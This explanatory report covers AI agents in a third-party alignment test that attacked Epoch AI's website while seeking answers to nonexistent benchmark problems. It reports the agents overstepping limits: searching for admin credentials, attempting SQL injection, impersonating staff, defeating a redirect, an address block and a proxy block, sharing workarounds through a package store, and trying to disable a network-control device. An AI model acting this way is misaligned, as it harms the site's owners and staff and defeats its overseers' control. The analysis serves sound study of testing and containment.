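# The October 2026 AI agent attacks on Epoch AI's website

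## Epoch AI, Trajectory Labs and the model under test

In October 2026, AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a non-profit organisation that studies trends in artificial intelligence, and impersonated members of its staff. The agents belonged to Trajectory Labs, PBC, a company that tests AI models. In its incident report of 14 November 2026, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, Epoch AI counted three separate events and said that the agents had accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs had asked the agents for the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs, and nobody had told them to break into anything.

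An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps. Scientific American similarly defines agents as models "connected to tools and designed to act across many steps". If someone asks for a train time, a chatbot replies using the information it already has, while an agent opens the railway's website, fills in the form and reads the result. If the form fails, the agent tries another way to get the same information. People pay for agents largely because they can do this, and much of what happened to Epoch in October consisted of agents trying another way after one had failed.

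### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch collects data on AI models, chips, data centres and companies, and publishes reports on where the trends point. For example, the 8 October issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, covered an estimate of how many AI agents could soon exist (nearly 2 billion at the upper bound, if they run on cheap models), trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, and a new initiative to audit benchmarks (Stewart, 2026). About forty agents turned up on Epoch's own site that month.

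Epoch also builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring methods that let people compare models. Its best known is FrontierMath, launched in November 2024. More than sixty mathematicians wrote original problems for it, many of them hard enough to take a specialist hours or days, and the leading models of the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Each problem has a definite answer, typically a number or other mathematical object, that a computer program can check. Epoch keeps most of the answers private.

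FrontierMath's answers have to stay secret because a score is meaningful only if the model worked the answers out. A leak can undermine this in two ways. An agent with internet access can look up an answer during a test. The answers can also end up in the web text that developers use to train new models, and a later model may then reproduce them without anyone having intended to cheat, which researchers call contamination. In both cases, the score rises without any improvement in the model's mathematical ability.

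FrontierMath is more exposed to this than a collection of essay questions. Because a program marks the answers, a complete answer key would be a few hundred mostly short entries, and a model that had them could answer without doing any mathematics. Epoch could not undo a leak, and once copies were circulating, nobody could say with confidence which models' scores still reflected ability. Epoch would have to commission new problems from specialists, and scores on the new set would not be comparable with scores on the old one.

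Epoch has already faced one dispute over access to the benchmark's answers. In January 2025 it acknowledged that OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark, had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch was holding back to check OpenAI's models independently. No answers had leaked to the public, but critics asked how far they could trust OpenAI's scores.

Secrecy matters for the benchmark problems whose solutions Epoch already holds, but one branch of the benchmark had no answer key to steal when it came out, because nobody had the answers. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced this set of 68 problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open as of August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The problems are stated in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof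 line by line.

This makes epoch.ai a natural target for an agent with instructions like the ones Trajectory Labs gave, largely because of the word "official". An agent can, at least in principle, find a correct answer by solving the problem, but an official answer exists only where the publisher keeps it. The agent therefore has to search for a document, and the obvious place to look is the publisher's website. 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news portal's summary of Trajectory Labs' own report, lists administrator logins and benchmark evaluation logs among the things the agents looked for.

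### Trajectory Labs, PBC

PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public benefit as well as to making money. Under the law of Delaware, where many American startups incorporate, a PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects and the benefit named in the charter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a PBC too. This duty is a weak protection for outsiders because only shareholders can sue to enforce it. An organisation whose website receives unwanted visits from a PBC's agents therefore gains no legal claim from the company's PBC status.

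Most public information about Trajectory Labs' business comes from its job advertisements. In late 2025, *AI Red Teamer (Contract)* offered $50 to $80 an hour to attack an unreleased product from a leading AI developer. It described the firm as "a stealth AI security startup working with leading AI companies" ("stealth" means that a startup keeps its business out of public view). A similar advertisement, *AI Red Teamer*, gave GPT-5, Claude and Gemini as examples of the models a recruit would work on, so the firm was recruiting people to work on Google's models well before Gemini 4 Argon existed.

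This kind of work is called red-teaming. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces the term to cybersecurity and the military, where it covers efforts to uncover problems "in a plan, organization, or technical system". With language models, it usually means trying to make the model misbehave. For example, a red-teamer might hide an instruction in a web page to see whether an agent that reads the page obeys it, an attack known as prompt injection. Trajectory Labs has recruited for this kind of work, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's listing *Head of Evaluations, AI Red Teaming*.

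By September 2026 the firm was advertising a broader role on the same board. The *Tech Lead, AI Safety* would work in Berkeley, California, leading "frontier AI safety and alignment evaluations" in partnership with the large AI developers, for $250,000 to $400,000 a year plus equity. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, rather than what it can do. For example, a tester might give an agent a programming job that cannot be done honestly, and watch whether the agent reports that it is stuck or quietly rewrites the checks so that its broken program passes. FrontierMath measures ability, but in October nobody was scoring the agents on mathematics, and the benchmark was only the subject of an impossible request.

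Is the Berkeley firm the company in Epoch's report? Almost certainly. Epoch's full title for the report places the events in "a third-party alignment evaluation", which is the work the Berkeley post involves, and the name is the same. The offer of equity fits as well, since a company has to have shares before it can give any away. The advertisements leave off the suffix PBC, though, so the match rests on the name and the line of work and not on a company register. They also suggest a young organisation: the board's *Expression of Interest* tells applicants to expect "an early-stage environment with shifting priorities". (The board's descriptions are AI-generated summaries, so their exact wording should not carry much weight.)

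An unrelated non-profit in downtown Toronto is also called Trajectory Labs. Since 1 January 2025 it has provided office space for about thirty people working on AI safety, and it also hosts talks, meetups and hackathons, with funding from Open Philanthropy. The two organisations are easy to confuse because both work in the small field of AI safety and have notices on the same websites, but the one involved in these events is a for-profit company with equity to offer.

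### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that Google gave it to people who defend computer systems before anyone else. This was presumably because a model that is good at finding security holes helps whoever has it. Google said Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals around the world use. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) described the Fairwind Program, which let selected defenders use the model without its usual restrictions. The wider release followed on 13 October, according to *Niewinny asystent?*, an article on the Polish technology site GeekWeek.

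Ordinary customers use the model with the restrictions in place. They typically reach it through an API, the programming interface by which one piece of software sends requests to another, and the developer applies protections called API safeguards to that traffic. For instance, a filter may block the reply to a customer who asks for working ransomware. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards that operate while the model is producing an answer, monitoring after launch, and action against the accounts of customers who break the rules.

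GeekWeek reported that Trajectory Labs left these safeguards on. The October events are therefore more informative about the product customers can buy than a test of the unrestricted version would have been. The safeguards may still have worked as Google designed them to. A filter that looks for malicious customers can catch a request for ransomware more easily than a request for the answers to some mathematics problems, where any harm comes from steps the agent chooses later.

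Trajectory Labs reported that the agents in its test ran on Gemini 4 Argon. It was in a position to know, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it, but GeekWeek reports that Epoch has not independently verified which models took part. A website's logs record incoming requests, which do not reliably reveal which language model wrote them.

### Two terms from computer security

A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a test from affecting anything outside it. One example is a virtual computer with no internet connection that holds a replica of a company's website. An agent inside can attack the replica without affecting the real site. But if the virtual computer can reach the internet, even through a channel that the tester has tried to restrict, the agent's actions can affect other people's machines. Trajectory Labs first ran agents that could reach the live site, epoch.ai.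 After speaking with Epoch AI, it tested on a local replica of the site, but it cut the agents off from the internet completely only in its final round.

SQL injection is one of the oldest attacks on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases, and many sites build these commands from what a visitor types, such as a surname in a search box. If the site does this carelessly, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead, and the database may carry it out. A search for one customer's record might then return everybody's. A well-built site treats whatever the visitor types as plain text, so the attack does nothing. Automated scanning programs try SQL injection on public websites all the time, and an attempt in the logs doesn't show that the attack succeeded. Epoch says the agents got no private data.

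### Dates

All three events probably fall after 13 October. Until then Google was giving Argon mainly to selected defenders, whereas Trajectory Labs tested the model with its ordinary safeguards on. According to 凤凰网, the firm later advised other testers to use a fully isolated sandbox even when the model is already public. It would be odd to stress this if its own test had involved a model that was not yet public.

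- **October 2026, first event:** agents probe the live site, and Epoch sets up a channel, the agent hotline, through which they can send messages to its staff.
- **The next morning:** Trajectory Labs contacts Epoch, and the two agree that testing will move to a local copy.
- **Later in October:** the second and third events take place.
- **2 November:** Trajectory Labs suspends its tests.
- **14 November:** Epoch publishes its incident report.

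## The first probing of epoch.ai and the agent hotline

The first visits by Trajectory Labs' agents to epoch.ai, a public site, probably looked much like anyone else's. *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, says that the test took place in late October and that the agents had access to the live site so they could look for the answers there. The agents went on to look for administrator credentials, try SQL injection and pose as Epoch employees.

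GeekWeek and 凤凰网 describe the same tactics, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The press coverage appears to be based on the two organisations' own reports, which Punto Informatico appears to have used through the security news site Bleeping Computer.

### How Epoch noticed

Epoch spotted the agents without help. 凤凰网 says that Epoch noticed abnormal activity, and Punto Informatico says that Epoch had already detected the attempts by the time it heard from the tester. Neither explains how Epoch recognized the agents.

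The agents were probably easier to spot by what they requested than by the volume of their requests. They sent a few requests a second, according to figures reported for the hours that followed, and a widely shared article can bring a website more traffic than that. A search engine's crawler, which collects pages for its index, mostly follows links from one page to the next. An agent looking for a way in requests pages that no link leads to, such as an administrator's login, and many of its guesses produce errors. A long run of these errors stands out in a server's log, particularly if the requests keep returning to one subject. An SQL injection attempt would have been a poorer clue because they are routine.

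The two targets that 凤凰网 names, administrator credentials and benchmark evaluation logs, make sense for an agent looking for official answers. An evaluation log records a model's run through a benchmark. It typically holds the text of each problem, the model's working and its answer, and often the correct answer as well, so a FrontierMath log could contain what the agents wanted. Administrator credentials could let an agent open files that the public cannot. Neither would have helped here, because the problems in the request did not exist, but an agent that finds nothing on the public pages may conclude that the answer is on the private ones.

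The reports do not give the number of SQL injection attempts or the parts of the site the agents targeted. The order of events is also unclear. Punto Informatico lists the injection attempts before the impersonation, while 凤凰网 mentions them last, after the messages. Epoch AI's site was a poor target for this attack because it is built with Astro, which by default prepares pages in advance and stores them as finished files. The server sends these files without consulting a database, so there is no database command to tamper with. Any part of the site that looks something up on request could still have been exposed.

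### The agent hotline

Epoch gave the agents a way to write to its staff, called the agent hotline, instead of blocking the unwanted traffic. According to 凤凰网, this helped observers learn more about what the agents were trying to do.

Epoch could see that somebody was trying to get into its site, but it had no quick way to find out who or why. A typical log entry gives an internet address, a time and the page requested. The address often belongs to a company that rents out computers, which usually will not name a customer to a stranger the same afternoon. Asking the agents took little effort. Blocking the addresses would have ended the observation without answering either question, and an operator with rented computers can return from a different address.

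Epoch presumably put a notice about the hotline on its site, since the agents could hardly have found a channel this new unless something there pointed them to it. A conventional scanning program would ignore such a notice because it checks each reply only for a few fixed signs, but an agent reads the page, and what it reads can change what it does next. Prompt injection exploits this weakness, but a site owner can also use it openly by putting a notice where an agent is likely to load it, such as the page that appears after a failed login.

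The hotline partly resembled a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to watch attackers. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so anyone who connects to it is suspect. Few people would have had reason to use the hotline either. But unlike a honeypot, which pretends to be something valuable, the hotline was what it claimed to be, if Epoch labelled it as an agent hotline.

### Three hours of traffic

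凤凰网 reports that over the next three hours, the agents sent 487 messages and made 36,411 requests to an interface that researchers had set up beforehand. That is about one message every 22 seconds and 3.4 requests a second.

The figures per agent depend on how many agents there were. 凤凰网 cites Trajectory Labs' report for its figure of about 40, while Punto Informatico says the researchers used 80. Both could be right, since 凤凰网 is counting the agents that began to probe the live site and Punto Informatico is counting the agents in the test. Perhaps half of them never probed anything, or the larger number might include later rounds.

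| Average over three hours | If 40 agents were active | If 80 agents were active |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per agent | about 910 | about 455 |
| Time between one agent's requests | 12 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Messages per agent | about 12 | about 6 |
| Time between one agent's messages | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |

These are averages, so a few persistent agents could have sent most of the messages while the others sent none.

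For a web server, 3.4 requests a second is light traffic. Opening one web page usually sets off dozens of requests, because the browser fetches each image, font and script separately. At fifty requests a page, the agents' three hours of activity would equal about 730 page views, or four a minute. Even a small organisation's site can handle that, especially if it consists mostly of static files. A short burst might have been much heavier than the average, and running a search takes a server more work than sending an image. But nothing in the totals suggests that the agents came close to knocking epoch.ai offline.

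The burden on staff was heavier. At a minute per message, one person would need just over eight hours to read all 487, and keeping up as they arrived would have occupied nearly three people. Somebody also had to check whether any of the agents' attempts had worked. A single successful request among tens of thousands could have exposed private files, and a defender cannot rule that out by looking at the average rate. Large companies have security teams for this work, but at a small research organisation it probably falls to people who have other work to do.

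The larger total, 36,411 requests, measures how active the agents were, and the number of attempted break-ins could be far smaller, whatever the interface was. There were about 75 requests for every message. If the interface was the software behind the hotline, most of the requests did something other than deliver a message. The most mundane explanation is that agents were checking for replies, since a program waiting for an answer often asks again every few seconds. If the interface was a decoy, the requests may have been attempts to get into it, which would be more serious. Trajectory Labs may also have set up the interface, since 凤凰网 does not identify the researchers, and some of the requests may then never have reached Epoch's server. The interface was most likely Epoch's, because the sentence about it follows directly from the description of the hotline.

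### Posing as staff

凤凰网 describes some messages in which an agent posed as a real member of Epoch's staff, and others in which an agent falsely claimed to be an engineer to ask for information about the benchmark. It doesn't give a count for either kind, and its wording doesn't rule out other kinds.

Both are examples of social engineering, which means getting access by deceiving people instead of defeating software. Neither required much skill. Research organisations publish staff names beside their articles, so an agent could borrow one without breaking into anything. But the lie would soon have been exposed, because in a small organisation the person reading the message can simply ask the colleague who supposedly wrote it. A claim to be "an engineer" is harder to disprove but less persuasive, because the reader will want to know who the engineer works for. A real colleague would also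 have had no reason to write through a channel meant for AI agents.

The same messages could do more damage elsewhere. Epoch's staff already knew that agents were probing the site, but a help desk that receives one such request among a hundred genuine ones has no warning. Even at Epoch, where staff could not have supplied answers to problems that did not exist, someone deceived by the messages might have sent a password or a file about real problems.

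The hotline also gave the agents an honest way to finish the job. An agent could have written that it was an AI agent, named the problem it was working on and asked whether an official answer existed. Epoch knows which problems are in its own benchmark and could have replied that there was no such problem. Asking would have been both proper and quickest. It therefore matters how many of the 487 messages were questions of this sort. If, hypothetically, 450 were honest and 37 were lies, the agents mostly did the right thing when they had the chance, but if the proportions were reversed, deception was their normal method. The published description, which refers only to "some" messages of one kind and "others" of another, is compatible with either.

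### What Epoch could tell from its own records

Until the next morning, Epoch had only its server records and the messages to go on. For some purposes these are the best evidence available, because they do not depend on the tester's honesty or record-keeping, and they show the agents' effect on the outside world, including anything the tester failed to notice. The agents also could not easily tamper with them, since altering Epoch's log would have required breaking into its server first. Transcripts on the tester's side are sometimes easier to alter. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, found that agents had researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts and had got some of the techniques to work.

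A log is much poorer evidence of motive. Investigators in the Hugging Face case could read the agents' written reasoning, and METR concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to understand how an automated scorer worked and were less interested in stealing the answers. An outsider looking at the break-in would very likely have guessed the opposite. Epoch was also an outsider, and its records would have fitted an AI developer trying to inflate a model's score, a criminal collecting passwords, or a customer who had given an agent a task and left it unattended. If the messages named the problems, Epoch's staff could see that these were not in FrontierMath, which was a good clue that the sender was not trying to cheat on the benchmark, since a cheater would have asked about problems that were in it.

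A log also cannot reliably show how many agents there were, because several agents may share one internet address and one agent may use several. The figures of 40 and 80 must therefore come from the tester's side. The messages would not have proved which model wrote them, because an agent willing to lie about being an engineer might also lie about being Gemini.

Other investigators have faced the same difficulty with less evidence. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied traces that agents had left on a public web security service. They found about 30,000 scans that potentially came from agents, graded their evidence as higher or moderate confidence, and linked only part of the activity to agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*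 (2026), the same group reported two crude, failed hacking attempts, including a basic SQL injection, but still wrote only that agents "appear to have" used aggressive techniques. That caution is appropriate when the evidence is requests passing through somebody else's service. Epoch had its own server's records and hundreds of messages written to its staff, so it could be more confident that it was dealing with agents, but not much more confident about whose they were.

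The messages need to be interpreted more carefully than the log because Epoch helped to bring them about. Without the hotline, agents would not have sent the 487 messages, and there might have been less impersonation. The notice that led agents to the hotline became part of what they were reading, and it may have led an agent that was looking for an unlocked page to try persuading someone instead. The lying still matters, because the notice invited agents to write but not to use false names, and many ordinary websites offer a similar opportunity through a contact form or support chat. But the messages only show what these agents did when they could write to staff who were waiting for them, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents impersonate people on websites in general.

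The 487 messages also do not represent 487 independent decisions. If the agents all ran on one model and had similar instructions, they would tend to have the same ideas, and a single agent might have used the same false identity in a dozen messages. The evidence shows that agents of this kind sometimes pose as staff, but we would need to know how many different agents did so, and how many had the chance and did not, to say how often it happens.

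Comparing the messages Epoch received through the hotline with those in Trajectory Labs' agent transcripts could settle some of this. If they matched one for one, only Trajectory Labs' agents had used the hotline. The transcripts would also show what each agent was trying to do when it wrote, and whether it mistook the hotline for a help desk or understood that the staff were expecting AI agents. 凤凰网 does not say which organisation produced the figure of 487.

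The next morning, Trajectory Labs told Epoch about the unauthorised activity. Epoch's staff had already received hundreds of messages from the agents but seem not to have known who was running them until then.

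## The later events, after Trajectory Labs contacted Epoch

Trajectory Labs contacted Epoch AI on the morning after the hotline exchange, and the two organisations agreed that further tests would use a local copy of epoch.ai. Some agents returned to the live site anyway, and did so again after Trajectory Labs tried to block them. Trajectory Labs then cut off direct connections to Epoch, but one agent obtained the site's pages through an outside service.

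### The agreement to use a copy

凤凰网, which relays Trajectory Labs' account, describes the move to a copy as a joint decision, while Punto Informatico says Epoch allowed the test to continue on a copy. Both can be true, since Trajectory Labs may have proposed the copy and Epoch accepted. Epoch apparently didn't insist that the tests stop, but it agreed only to tests on the copy, so any agent that reached the live site after that breached the arrangement between the two organisations. No such arrangement existed on the first day.

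A copy of Epoch's site protects the staff as well as the site, because messages sent through the copy's contact form don't reach them. If Trajectory Labs made its copy from the public pages, the copy also contained no real passwords or FrontierMath answers.

A tester loses little by using a copy of the site, because the agents were looking for answers that did not exist and would fail on the copy just as they had on the original. A tester can also change a copy in ways that no owner would accept on a working website, such as adding vulnerabilities to see what an agent does when a break-in would succeed. 凤凰网 mentions a deliberately vulnerable version of Epoch's site, which was presumably this copy or a variant of it.

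But the agreement only changed which site the agents were supposed to visit. They still had internet access, and the real epoch.ai was still online. Trajectory Labs relied on a redirect, a network setting that sends requests for one site to another location, so that agents requesting epoch.ai would get the copy.

The firm may have had good reasons to leave the connection in place. Agents often need to download software while they work, and a model that is cut off may treat the situation as a test and behave differently. Trajectory Labs could have kept the tests somewhat realistic by supplying the software in advance, but that takes time, and it seems to have resumed testing quickly.

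### Three restrictions and three ways round them

Some of the agents worked out that they were looking at a copy. Neither outlet explains how, but replicas often have obvious faults, such as broken links or a search box that finds nothing. These agents then located the real site, got past the redirect and reconnected to epoch.ai.

Trajectory Labs responded by blocking the network address that the agents were using to reach Epoch. The agents found another address and could open Epoch's pages again.

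The firm then set its proxy, which relays the agents' traffic to the internet, to refuse every direct connection to Epoch. This seems to have stopped the direct visits, since neither outlet reports another. But one agent found an outside service that would fetch the site's content and pass it on. According to Punto Informatico, this content was public.

All three restrictions were what security engineers call blocklists. Each closed the route that Trajectory Labs knew about and left the rest of the internet open. A blocklist works only if whoever writes it can anticipate every route. The restrictions might well have stopped a conventional program, but these agents looked for other routes, and Trajectory Labs had told them never to give up.

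The usual alternative is an allowlist, which blocks all but a few named destinations. It would have blocked the outside service too, unless somebody had listed it. But with an allowlist, an agent fails whenever it needs something the tester did not foresee, and somebody then has to decide whether to add it. An agent may also use a permitted service for an unintended purpose. The agents in this test did something similar when they turned a store of software packages into a shared message board. For a test that needs only a copied website, having no connection is safer, and Trajectory Labs adopted that arrangement for its final round.

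The agents may not have understood every restriction as a prohibition. An engineer who finds that a website's name leads to a faulty copy will often look for the real site, and most people would call that troubleshooting. A blocked address can look just like a broken server. A proxy's refusal is harder to misread, because it often includes a message that the network does not permit the connection. The agent that turned to an outside service therefore probably had the clearest sign that somebody wanted it to stay away, although the page it fetched was public.

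It is unclear whether Trajectory Labs also explicitly told the agents to stay off the live site. Punto Informatico discusses the episode under a heading about agents ignoring instructions, but the article describes only technical barriers, and 凤凰网 doesn't mention such an instruction either. If the agents had been told, they disobeyed by returning to epoch.ai. Otherwise, they had to infer the boundary from a series of failed connections while under an order to keep going. Most employees would have inferred it by the time the proxy refused them, if not earlier.

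### Who noticed, and how quickly

Trajectory Labs imposed the restrictions on its own network in response to both direct returns, so it must have known about them by then. It could have learned of them from the proxy's records, the agents' transcripts, or Epoch. Epoch had good reason to watch its logs that week, and direct visits from the tester's network would have appeared in them.

Epoch could hardly have identified the visit through the outside service on its own. Its server would have recorded a request from that service for a public page, and the request need not have shown that an AI agent in someone else's test was behind it. Trajectory Labs almost certainly discovered the visit, so what Epoch knows about it depends on how thoroughly the firm searched its records and how much it shared. Other agents could have done the same thing without Epoch noticing.

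Neither outlet says how long the agents were back on the live site before Trajectory Labs blocked them. The delay matters because the agents had made about 12,000 requests an hour on the first day. Even if only a tenth as many returned, each working at the same pace, every hour they went unnoticed would have added about 1,200 requests for someone to check.

The dates are only slightly clearer. Epoch AI places all three events in October, and Punto Informatico dates the test to the end of the month. GeekWeek's *Gemini wymknął się spod kontroli. Badacze musieli zatrzymać testy* lists the agents' behaviour in isolated environments among the reasons Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November, so the offline round came before then. If "the end of the month" means after 20 October, less than two weeks passed between the first probing and the suspension, and the firm changed the agents' surroundings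 at least four times in that period. Trajectory Labs seems to have been repairing the test while it continued to run, with little time between rounds to consider what an agent might try next.

### How serious each kind of act was

The agents' actions ranged from loading Epoch's public pages to lying to its staff, but journalists tend to describe them all as one attack.

The agent's visit counts as an incident because Trajectory Labs had agreed to keep its agents on a copy of Epoch's site and had just blocked direct connections. Epoch's pages are public, and if a person had fetched one through an outside service, Epoch would have had no reason to object or even notice. The visit did Epoch almost no harm, but Trajectory Labs learned that it could not keep a promise about where its agents would go.

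The SQL injection attempts and the search for administrator credentials were part of the first event. It is less clear whether the agents resumed them when they returned. That would be worse than just loading pages, even if the attempts failed, because the next one might find a real weakness. 凤凰网 and Punto Informatico both write that the agents reached Epoch's "infrastructure" again. The word suggests a break-in, but it also covers the server that delivers the home page. 凤凰网 describes the return after the address block simply as regaining access to pages.

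GeekWeek goes further and writes that the agents repeatedly tried to break into Epoch's servers during the October tests. That could refer to the first day alone, when many agents made many attempts. Epoch's summary, that agents "probed our site and impersonated staff", covers all three events together, so it doesn't show whether the break-in attempts continued after the first day. It seems more likely that they didn't, because both detailed accounts list the attacks on the first day and mention none on the live site afterwards. Even so, an agent that had worked so hard to get back to epoch.ai was probably still looking for the answers, and might have done more than read the site.

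One agent broke into the deliberately vulnerable version of the site, according to 凤凰网. Using a method that another agent had shared, it obtained credentials and opened pages with them. The credentials presumably belonged to the test, in which case the agent took nothing of Epoch's. The break-in still shows that at least one agent would use stolen credentials, which the failed attempts on the live site could not show. 凤凰网 also reports that some agents tried to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, but does not say which site it protected.

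Deceiving a person was the most serious of these acts. A staff member who sees through one false message may still believe the next, particularly when tired or in a hurry, whereas a well-built site rejects the same malicious input every time. False messages also do some damage when nobody believes them, because colleagues start to doubt genuine ones. All the impersonation in the two detailed accounts happened through the hotline, before the agreement. The copy made impersonation harder to repeat, because an agent had to get back to the live site before it could write to anyone at Epoch.

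Epoch seems to have suffered the worst of the agents' behaviour on the first day, when Trajectory Labs was letting them use the live site. Their later actions there were milder, judging by the accounts, but they took them despite measures meant to keep them out. That makes the later events at least as worrying as the first for anyone planning a similar test.

### Matching the steps to Epoch's three events

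Epoch counts three events, but press accounts of Trajectory Labs' report describe four occasions on which the agents could reach Epoch's pages or systems: the original probing, the return past the redirect, the return after the address block, and the retrieval through the outside service. Neither 凤凰网 nor Punto Informatico matches these four occasions to Epoch's three events.

Epoch's second event was probably the two direct returns, and its third was probably the use of the outside proxy service. Only a block on one address separated the direct returns, so they may well have happened in a single run, whereas the switch to the proxy looks like the start of a new one. It is also plausible that Epoch counted each direct return as an event and left out the use of the proxy because no agent connected to epoch.ai that time. That would make sense if Epoch was counting from its own logs. The table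 follows the first, more likely match, so its division between the second and third events is an inference.

| Event | Date | Intended target | What reached epoch.ai | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | October, probably late in the month | The live site | Searches for administrator credentials, SQL injection attempts, and messages to staff, some under false identities | Epoch opened the hotline; the next morning the two organisations agreed to use a local copy |
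| Second (probable match) | Later in October | The local copy | Direct connections from agents that had got past the redirect, and more after Trajectory Labs blocked one address; no new attacks reported | Trajectory Labs blocked the address, then all direct connections to Epoch |
| Third (probable match) | Later in October, by the 31st | The local copy | A request for public content, made by an outside service for one agent | Trajectory Labs moved the agents offline for a final round, then suspended its tests on 2 November |

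## How the test was set up and what it can show about the agents

Trajectory Labs wanted to see whether agents would break safety limits to finish a job, according to 凤凰网, so it asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that do not exist. It also told them repeatedly that they must "NEVER" give up and "NEVER" stop (the capitals appear in GeekWeek's Polish version of the order), and it left Google's API safeguards on. The agents did break limits, but it is harder to say how much of this was due to Gemini 4 Argon and how much to the impossible task combined with the order to keep going.

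### Why testers use impossible tasks

An agent that returns the right answer to a solvable mathematics problem may have solved it or copied the answer, and somebody has to read through its steps to find out. If the task is impossible, the agent can only honestly report failure. Any claim of success is false, so the tester can spot it immediately and then look at what the agent did.

Testers often give models impossible programming tasks, such as writing a program that passes two contradictory checks. Anthropic used an evaluation called Claude Code Impossible Tasks to test Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. The models cheated much less when Anthropic added a prompt that discouraged cheating.

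An agent can also fail this kind of test by making up an answer, without breaking into anything. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that across many models, those that cheated more on agent tasks also tended to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. The study suggests that some models may have a general tendency to bluff, but it describes the evidence as weak and notes that the developers' priorities could explain both behaviors. 凤凰网 doesn't report whether any agent submitted an invented FrontierMath answer, which would have been dishonest but would not have involved attacking Epoch AI.

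Unlike in the programming example, the agents could not easily tell that Trajectory Labs' task was impossible. Anyone who reads two contradictory checks can see that both cannot be satisfied, but an agent that finds no FrontierMath answer on the public pages may conclude that Epoch keeps it private.

This helps explain why the agents kept looking, but it doesn't justify what they did next. If Epoch had kept an answer private, it presumably did not want a stranger's agent to have it. An agent could truthfully have reported that it had found no published answer, whether or not it suspected the problem was invented.

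Inventing the problems also partly protected FrontierMath, because no agent could retrieve the answers it was sent to find. However, Epoch's evaluation logs may contain answers to real problems.

### The order never to give up

An impossible task tests honesty best when the agent is free to report failure. Trajectory Labs' order limited that freedom. Taken literally, it forbade an agent to write "I could not find this" and end its run. The agents therefore had to choose between finishing honestly and following the order, which makes their refusal to stop much less surprising.

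The agents could have continued to follow the order harmlessly. For example, an agent could have searched public pages indefinitely while reporting that it had found nothing so far, which would have wasted time and money but satisfied the order. The order therefore does more to explain why the agents carried on than why they tried to break in or lied about who they were.

Ordinary customers give similar orders. They tell agents to keep going until the work is done, because agents sometimes stop halfway or ask questions that customers think the agents could have answered themselves. Trajectory Labs used a stronger version of this instruction and repeated it. Testing a model under extreme instructions is a good way to find out what it might do, but it provides little evidence of how often the model does it for customers who give milder instructions.

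Small changes in wording can affect how a model behaves. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests of earlier Gemini models, including a set called Gram. According to a reader's comment on the post, sabotage became less common after phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" and "sandboxed environment" were removed. A repeated order never to give up could well have a larger effect, because it is an instruction, while those phrases only describe the model and its surroundings.

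### What the safeguards rule out

Trajectory Labs left the API safeguards on, so disabled safeguards cannot explain the agents' behaviour. They are a possible explanation for an incident in July at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models "under deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled.

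But the safeguards may not have covered much of what the agents did. In its safety report on Argon, Google evaluated the coverage of its misuse safeguards in two areas: cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Trajectory Labs' request falls in neither area. An SQL injection attempt falls under cybersecurity, but web developers also try SQL injection on their own sites to test their security, and a filter that checks only the command may not be able to tell whose site is the target. Impersonation is even harder to catch this way, because whether "I am an engineer" is false depends on who wrote it.

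According to 凤凰网, Trajectory Labs has since acknowledged that it relied too heavily on the model's built-in protections and added none of its own. The test therefore shows that the built-in protections did not prevent this behaviour, but not whether they failed to detect it or were never meant to stop it.

### What the tester's records add

A tester's records can include an agent's instructions, the tools it used, the results it got and often the reasoning it wrote between steps. Such records are probably how the firm knew that some agents had recognised the local copy as a copy. Epoch could not have learned this from its own logs.

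The firm's technical analysis also found that the agents used a store of software packages as a shared message board, where they exchanged ways around restrictions. This is another reason not to treat the agents' acts as independent decisions, because if ten agents tried the same trick, nine might have learned it from the tenth. The board also made the group more capable than any one agent, since a stuck agent could use what another had worked out.

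In the final round, which had no internet access, some agents tried to turn off a simulated device that controlled access to the network. This is stronger evidence than their earlier search for other routes to epoch.ai, because a device that controls access is hard to mistake for a fault. But the agents may have realised that the device was simulated and thought that dealing with it was part of the exercise.

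The round resembled what *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* calls a honeypot evaluation, which gives a model a realistic opportunity to misbehave, such as a chance to tamper with the system that monitors it. A well-behaved model "would have no reason to pursue" the opportunity, so taking it suggests that the model has some aim beyond its task. Trajectory Labs' agents did have a reason, because the device blocked their way to where they expected to find the answers. Their attempts suggest that they gave completing the task priority over respecting the control, but are weak evidence of any other aim.

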